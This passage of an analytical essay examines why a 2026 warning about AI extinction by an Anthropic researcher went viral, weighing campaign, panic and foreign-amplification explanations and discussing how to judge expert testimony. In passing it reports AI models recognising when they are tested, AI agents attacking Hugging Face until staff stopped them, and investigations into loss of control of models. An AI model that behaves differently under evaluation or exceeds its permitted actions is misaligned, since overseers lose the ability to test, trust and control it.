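If each of the ten people in the group chat had 200,000 followers and every follower saw the post, that would produce 2 million views, twice what Sharma got in 48 hours. But PBS News Hour reported the next day that the post had already passed 70 million views, so those followers would account for less than 3% of the total. The rest would have to come from other people sharing the post, X's algorithm and the news.

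Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* similarly argues that if a fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image, since it pays for plenty of messages of its own. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone bought the audience, but a weaker reason to doubt that the launch was well planned, because a few early shares might have decided whether the post spread at all.

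Obsolete also reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project connected Build American AI, the industry-backed advocacy group, to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away and posted a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, an account linked to people who wanted less regulation posted some of the most extreme talk of doom online, which makes it harder to judge alarming posts by appearance.

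#### Foreign accounts and Anthropic's interests

No known analysis examines the role of state-linked accounts in spreading Coxon's post. The critics who alleged coordination named American advocates, donors and a communications firm, but no foreign accounts. Some state-linked accounts may well have joined in, as they have with other popular American arguments. To find out whether they made a difference, investigators would need X's records of who shared the post in the first few hours.

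Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or "fear marketing" before a public share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But a company seeking investors would not normally want its own safety researchers to say that it had no plan for controlling its future products. The November offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and its value fell to $1.3 trillion on the first day of trading. These figures don't support the marketing theory, though nobody can know what investors would have paid if Coxon had kept quiet.

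### How long attention lasted

Views of the post leveled off well before journalists stopped writing about its author. About two-fifths of the views came in roughly the first day, and nearly all came in the first five. The post had 169 million views by September 13 and just over 170 million near the end of the month.

On October 5, Coxon went to testify at a New York City Council hearing on AI. news.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) quotes him as calling AI companies extremely reckless and suggesting that some kind of slowdown might be necessary. *The Daily Show* broadcast his interview with Stewart the same day. Stewart asked how many people in the industry had spoken about the dangers: "Ten of you? Fifteen?" More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* that summer, so even someone preparing to interview Coxon seems to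 have missed or forgotten the letter.

By November, some of the coverage was about Coxon himself. At a Stanford event, he called his remaining OpenAI shares "blood money" but said he would keep them, and NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he was no longer sure he had been right to leave Anthropic. Days later, after people ridiculed him online, he promised to donate the value of the shares to AI safety organisations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP interviewed him at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, more than ten weeks after he resigned.

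The public was more worried about prices than about AI. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) describes a survey of 5,062 adults between September 28 and October 4. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 73% for the price of food and consumer goods and 74% for gasoline and energy. The share very concerned about energy prices had been 43% in January, before the war with Iran, and the 31-point rise shows how far public concern can move when an event affects what nearly everyone pays.

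AI remained a secondary national issue in polls later that autumn. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published by Gallup at the end of October, reported that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. An AP-NORC survey just before the November 3 election put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Yet in a separate poll cited in the same article, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community.

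All of these polls came before the election. None repeated Shor's question, so they cannot show whether AI still ranked 22nd. A later ranking from the same series would be the best test of whether the September rise lasted.

### What each explanation would have predicted

The four explanations for public concern imply different predictions about when a warning will spread, how far, among whom and for how long. Nobody made these predictions beforehand, so an explanation's fit with what happened is weaker evidence for it than a successful forecast would have been.

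| Explanation | Timing | Reach | Audience | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign operations | Whenever it suits a rival state | Early shares from fake accounts | Often few real people | As long as operators keep posting |
| News-driven panic | After an alarming story | Much larger than the new information warrants | The general public | Usually short |
| Organised campaign | Planned, with journalists ready | Starts among allies | Legislators and the press | As long as organisers can supply new material |
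| Real events and sincere experts | Soon after an event | Grows as experts confirm the warning | People who follow AI, then others | As long as similar events continue |

Salience jumped seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a delay that is hard to explain if people were simply reacting to events. The Hugging Face incident may have made the public more receptive, but something else was needed to draw its attention. The campaign explanation better accounts for why the jump came on that exact evening, since Coxon and the Wall Street Journal had arranged the timing.

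A campaign is a weaker explanation for the size of the audience. Wealthy donors were already funding AI safety groups when Leike and Sharma resigned, and neither of their posts drew an audience close to the size of Coxon's. To explain the difference, critics would have to show that organisers did something new in September 2026. They could point to an interview arranged in advance or help from a communications firm, but advocates for all kinds of causes use both, usually without reaching 100 million views.

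Panic better explains how far the post spread. Coxon's claim contained little that Hinton and others had not already said, and a post can reach a huge audience very quickly when people share it because everyone else is. But much of the claim was new to its readers. Axios describes millions of people discovering that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. Someone who learns this and then sees a senior Anthropic researcher confirm it has reason to be alarmed, regardless of how many others are sharing the post.

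How long the attention lasted partly supports both sides. Views of the post fell to almost nothing within a week, as would be expected in a panic. Official interest lasted longer and often concerned the behaviour of AI systems rather than Coxon's forecast. Mowshowitz reports that California's attorney general issued a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents and the loss of control of their models. Investigators can establish what those systems did even if the public has stopped paying attention.

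## How to separate sincere expert concern from amplified concern

Arguments about Jacob Coxon's resignation often did not separate whether he believed what he wrote, whether it was true, and why so many people saw it. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) questioned his motives by listing who had reposted him and who had paid for his scholarship, but conceded that none of this necessarily disproved his claims. A quick repost from an ally helps explain why a message spread, but it is weak evidence about whether the writer was sincere and no evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

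A speaker's sincerity doesn't determine whether a claim is true. The Chinese operators who posted about electricity auctions were pretending to be worried Americans, but the auction price had in fact reached its cap. Many of the Britons who feared satanic cults in the early 1990s were sincere and, as far as anyone can tell, wrong. Sincerity, spread and truth also need different evidence. A speaker's behaviour can reveal sincerity, and a platform's records can reveal how a post spread, but checking whether a claim about AI is true requires research on AI.

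### When the origin of a claim matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from. The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and its scientists were among the first to link smoking to cancer. When Western countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry quickly brought up the Nazis. That history was irrelevant because by then doctors had overwhelming evidence of the harm, and none of it depended on trusting Nazis.

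But Boudry's main point is that origins often matter. Suppose a man says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and his friends then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions. The CIA may still be listening, but his word was their only evidence, and they now have much less reason to trust it. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. Facts about a speaker can matter when people rely on the speaker's word, but they don't affect whether the speaker's reasoning is valid.

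Expert warnings usually combine testimony with claims that others can check. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, this was mostly testimony. Readers could not check how he reached the number, so his training, honesty and interests were all relevant. His colleague Coxon told Axios that AI models now recognise when people are testing them, which other researchers can check by running their own tests. Once they have, it no longer matters why Coxon mentioned it or who arranged the interview.

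*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) explains why a bad origin seldom shows that a claim is false. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by consulting a toy fortune-telling ball will be right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from the ball takes away a reason to hold it but gives no reason to believe the opposite. That would require an "anti-reliable" source, one that is wrong more often than right. Few propagandists are wrong that often, because true claims are useful to them. The Chinese accounts, for example, linked to genuine news articles.

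### How much a repeated warning should count

The Hugging Face calculation uses Bayes' rule, in which evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds. The rule can also show how far a warning should change someone's mind. Suppose a person again starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each warning is twice as likely if the claim is true.

| What the person hears | Odds afterwards | Probability |
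|---|---|---|
| One warning | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| One warning, repeated five times | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Five warnings from experts who partly relied on one another | About 4 to 9 | 32% |
| Five independent warnings | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| Any number of posts from an account that would repeat the claim whether or not it was true | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Five independent warnings each double the odds, multiplying them by 32 in total. In the partly dependent case, the first warning doubles the odds and each later one raises them by only a fifth. Posts from the account in the last row should neither raise nor lower the estimate, because they would be equally likely whether or not the claim were true.

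The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved the general result behind these figures in *Experts* (2001), which asks how a layperson can choose between specialists who disagree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if he is usually right. The same is true of anyone who is equally likely to adopt another person's opinion whether it is true or false, even if they adopt it only 40% of the time.

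Experts can learn from one another and still be independent in this sense. An expert can add weight by running a separate experiment, or by checking a colleague's reasoning for missed flaws and finding none. In either case, the expert might have caught a mistake. Goldman thinks it is reasonable to assume that scientists are partly independent, because they often criticise one another. A small group of careful, independent experts can outweigh a larger group that takes its views from a few leaders.

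Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One difficulty is that followers may have good reasons for choosing whom to follow. If 50 engineers have each worked with a colleague for years and decided that she has excellent judgement, their habit of repeating her opinions is a reason to take her more seriously. But this is only evidence of her good judgement, which is much weaker than 50 separate investigations of the question would be.

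Suppose someone hears five warnings, takes them for independent and moves from 10% to 78%, then discovers that four were copies of the fifth. By the same arithmetic, they should go back to 18%, the estimate that one warning supports. Returning to 10% would ignore a real warning, and dropping below 10% would treat the copying as evidence that the claim is false.

#### People who say nothing

Counting only the experts who speak can also mislead. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of giving a warning if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. A warning is still twice as likely if the claim is true, but silence is evidence against the claim, because 40% of experts would stay silent if it were true and 70% if it were false. If five out of ten such experts independently give warnings and five say nothing, the probability that the claim is true is only about 18%, the same as after a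 single warning.

Silence is weaker evidence when speaking is difficult. Mowshowitz writes that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction risk, mainly through cultural pressure, and that some employees, especially at Anthropic, also lack permission to do so. If such pressure cut the chances of speaking from 60% and 30% to 6% and 3%, five warnings and five silences would leave the probability at about 75%. People who cite the number of warnings, or the number of employees who did not sign a letter, therefore need to know how free everyone was to speak.

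### Signs that a speaker is sincere

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that people who rely on testimony depend on the speaker's reliability and sincerity. They often know little about either, but what the speaker did before and after giving a warning can help them judge sincerity.

A campaign can't have created a view that someone already held when it began. Coxon received a "Long-Term Future Scholarship" in 2022, so he had probably been interested in humanity's long-term prospects for at least four years before he resigned. That makes it less likely that anyone recruited him to play a part in 2026. However, an earlier campaign may have produced the view, and scholarship applicants have a reason to share the funder's concerns, or to say they do.

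A costly signal is an act that would bring a significant loss to someone who did not believe what they were saying. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. Someone faking a fear of AI for attention could have waited until then and kept the money. But Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, and he gained hundreds of thousands of followers within hours. He may also have disliked the job for other reasons.

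Even a large sacrifice is evidence only that a person is sincere. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control even though it hurts her fundraising. Voters may admire her courage, but it doesn't prove that her position is correct.

A third sign is whether people say the same thing in private as in public. If AI executives are more fearful in private than in the press, as Coxon claimed, they are doing the opposite of exaggerating the danger to sell a product. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, but lawsuits sometimes make private papers public. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI brought out notes by Greg Brockman, now the company's president. He wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" in September 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit (Fortune, 2026).

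The notes are good evidence that Brockman cared about money as well as the mission, but poor evidence about whether he feared AI, since a person can want to be a billionaire and also worry about human extinction. Private messages can also be strategic. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk was a possible backer who already worried about AI, so Altman had a reason to sound worried too.

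The journalist Karen Hao, who has written a book about OpenAI, takes the sceptical view in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. She argues that Altman could not match Google's money or head start, and chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission to attract talent and public goodwill. That explains why the mission was useful to him, but he could also have believed in it.

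### Signs that a speaker has evidence

A sincere expert can still be wrong, so people also need to know whether the expert has evidence of their own. Goldman suggests looking at each side's arguments, how many other experts agree, what those experts think of the speaker's competence, and the speaker's interests, biases and past record.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they are independent, and how independent they are depends on the claim. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon was strong extra evidence of what people at Anthropic believe. It added much less to the case that AI could kill everyone, because the two had worked at the same company and probably knew the same arguments. Sources can also look more independent than they are, like the three congressional letters that all relied on Sam Lyman's research. But it is also a mistake to dismiss colleagues as repeating one another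 when each has examined the same AI system and reached a separate conclusion.

Whole fields can share a bias, which is harder for outsiders to notice. Hao thinks this has happened among people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. She calls the belief "quasi-religious" and says that neither those who expect utopia nor those who expect catastrophe could explain to her exactly how it would happen. She said this in 2025, and AI has since become far more capable, so the belief that AGI is possible rests on more than faith. It is still fair to ask any expert about the remaining steps to either outcome, though some, such as Nick Bostrom, have published detailed answers.

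An expert who responds to evidence should sometimes change position, and not always in the same direction. Geoffrey Hinton became more worried, while Coxon became more hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that the attack on Hugging Face had made such agreements "more viable". He also told Mills that the industry's fear of China could be excessive. Someone reciting a campaign's script would be less likely to volunteer these views, although a well-trained spokesperson might concede a few points to seem fair.

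A change of position can also mislead, because people follow fashion. An expert who became alarmed in September 2026 may have learned something or may just have been following others. One who held steady may be stubborn or may have expected such incidents all along. These explanations are easier to tell apart if experts say in advance what would change their minds.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best guide available to a layperson. In Goldman's example, ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether one happens. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such predictions has earned some trust on questions that nobody else can check yet.

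AI experts have made a few forecasts that can now be checked, including a correct one that AI systems would get around restrictions and an incorrect one by I. J. Good about the year 2000. But nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, so experts can build a track record only from smaller predictions, and someone who is good at those may still be bad at predicting extinction.

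### Experts who dismiss the risk

The same questions apply to people who say that extinction is very unlikely. Yann LeCun expressed doubts about language models long before the 2026 backlash, which is good evidence that he means them. But he also worked for years at Meta, which had an interest in keeping the public calm. Loyalty to the industry is less likely to explain Heidy Khlaaf's scepticism, because her employer, the AI Now Institute, often criticises AI companies.

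Goldman cites a 1999 study which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a reason to give less weight to reassurance from people whom AI companies pay, and to warnings from people whose donors fear extinction. It does not show which studies were wrong, since companies may have mainly funded studies of promising drugs. The most informative statements go against the speaker's interests, such as Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent AI. It would be similarly informative if a researcher at a safety group gave up a grant because they had concluded that extinction was very unlikely.

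People also pay to spread reassurance, as Build American AI did through influencers. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against big technology companies, adds that the campaign cultivated "left-of-center" influencers. If an influencer would praise AI for a fee whether or not it was safe, the praise should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Learning that someone paid for the praise should not raise that estimate either.

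Sceptics should respond to evidence too. A sceptic who never mentions the Hugging Face attack is ignoring an awkward fact, and so is a worried expert who leaves out that OpenAI's staff stopped the agents once they noticed.

In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero discusses the hardest case, where all the available experts may be biased or have interests that differ from the public's. He suspects this is usual, and it is certainly common in AI, where most people with direct knowledge of the leading systems work for the companies that build them. Claims that outsiders can check are therefore much more valuable. A company's published test results, or an investigator's access to its logs, can settle some points without anyone deciding whom to trust.

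### When foreign amplification becomes an excuse

When foreign accounts are shown to have repeated a complaint, people may be tempted to dismiss everyone who makes it. Writing for Project Censored, which monitors the American news media, Roth (2026) warned in July that officials and companies might use Alethea's report on foreign propaganda about data centres in this way. The report contained no evidence that foreign states had seeded or amplified other criticism of AI, such as the charge that it perpetuates inequality. Roth feared that promoters of AI would apply its findings to this other criticism anyway, and that critics would then censor themselves to avoid being called foreign agents or their dupes.

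Roth compares this with the years after the 2016 election, when, he argues, sensational coverage of Russian propaganda helped to discredit real American activists. He names no one whom the reports on data centres had silenced, so his warning was a prediction. But some politicians had already treated a motive as grounds for accusation. Domino Theory reports that Representative Brett Guthrie asked an industry audience in March what China would do to keep Americans from building data centres, and answered that it would use America's free press to influence people. Guthrie may well have been sincere, but he spoke two months before Lyman's report and three months before OpenAI's, so he cannot have based his suspicion on their published findings.

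Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive* points out that blaming a hostile foreign power for opposition to a data centre is convenient for developers, because building it then becomes a patriotic duty. It argues that foreign operators will keep exploiting local worries, but that this "doesn't delegitimize the concerns themselves". A county official who learns that Chinese accounts have shared a resident's complaint about her electricity bill still has to find out whether the data centre will raise her bill.

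People who publish such findings reply that exposing foreign influence protects debate. Lyman told the Michigan radio station WHMI that an honest conversation about AI safety "requires filtering any foreign influence", and that his report let citizens see who was funding the campaigns. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, accepts that some objections to data centres are legitimate and that the Chinese operation seems to have had little effect, but it considers interference especially unwelcome while Americans weigh those objections. OpenAI thought the operation significant because it showed that Chinese operators were testing arguments against American AI infrastructure.

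This reply is sound for fake accounts. If one person in China posts complaints as 50 different neighbours, readers get a false idea of local opinion, and exposing the accounts corrects it. Readers who know who is behind an account can still consider its argument. But Lyman's word "filtering" could also include excluding every claim that a rival state has repeated, which would let that state discredit any true criticism by repeating it. Lyman was also suspicious of the two Chinese scholars on the Sanders panel, who had hidden nothing.

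Whether exposure helps depends on how much investigators disclose. DiResta writes that platforms used to give outside researchers data on the accounts they had removed, so that the researchers could test the platform's claim about who was responsible and see whether anyone had paid attention. The evidence did not always support the platform. Her group at Stanford also investigated covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon, which made it harder to accuse the group of looking only for America's enemies. Sometimes the most important finding was that an ominous-sounding campaign had spent months "yelling into the void". X made an alarming announcement about its 200 Chinese accounts without giving the public the data needed to judge it.

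Critics of the AI industry make the same mistake in reverse if they reject the findings just because OpenAI and X benefit from them. Darren Linvill independently confirmed part of the findings.
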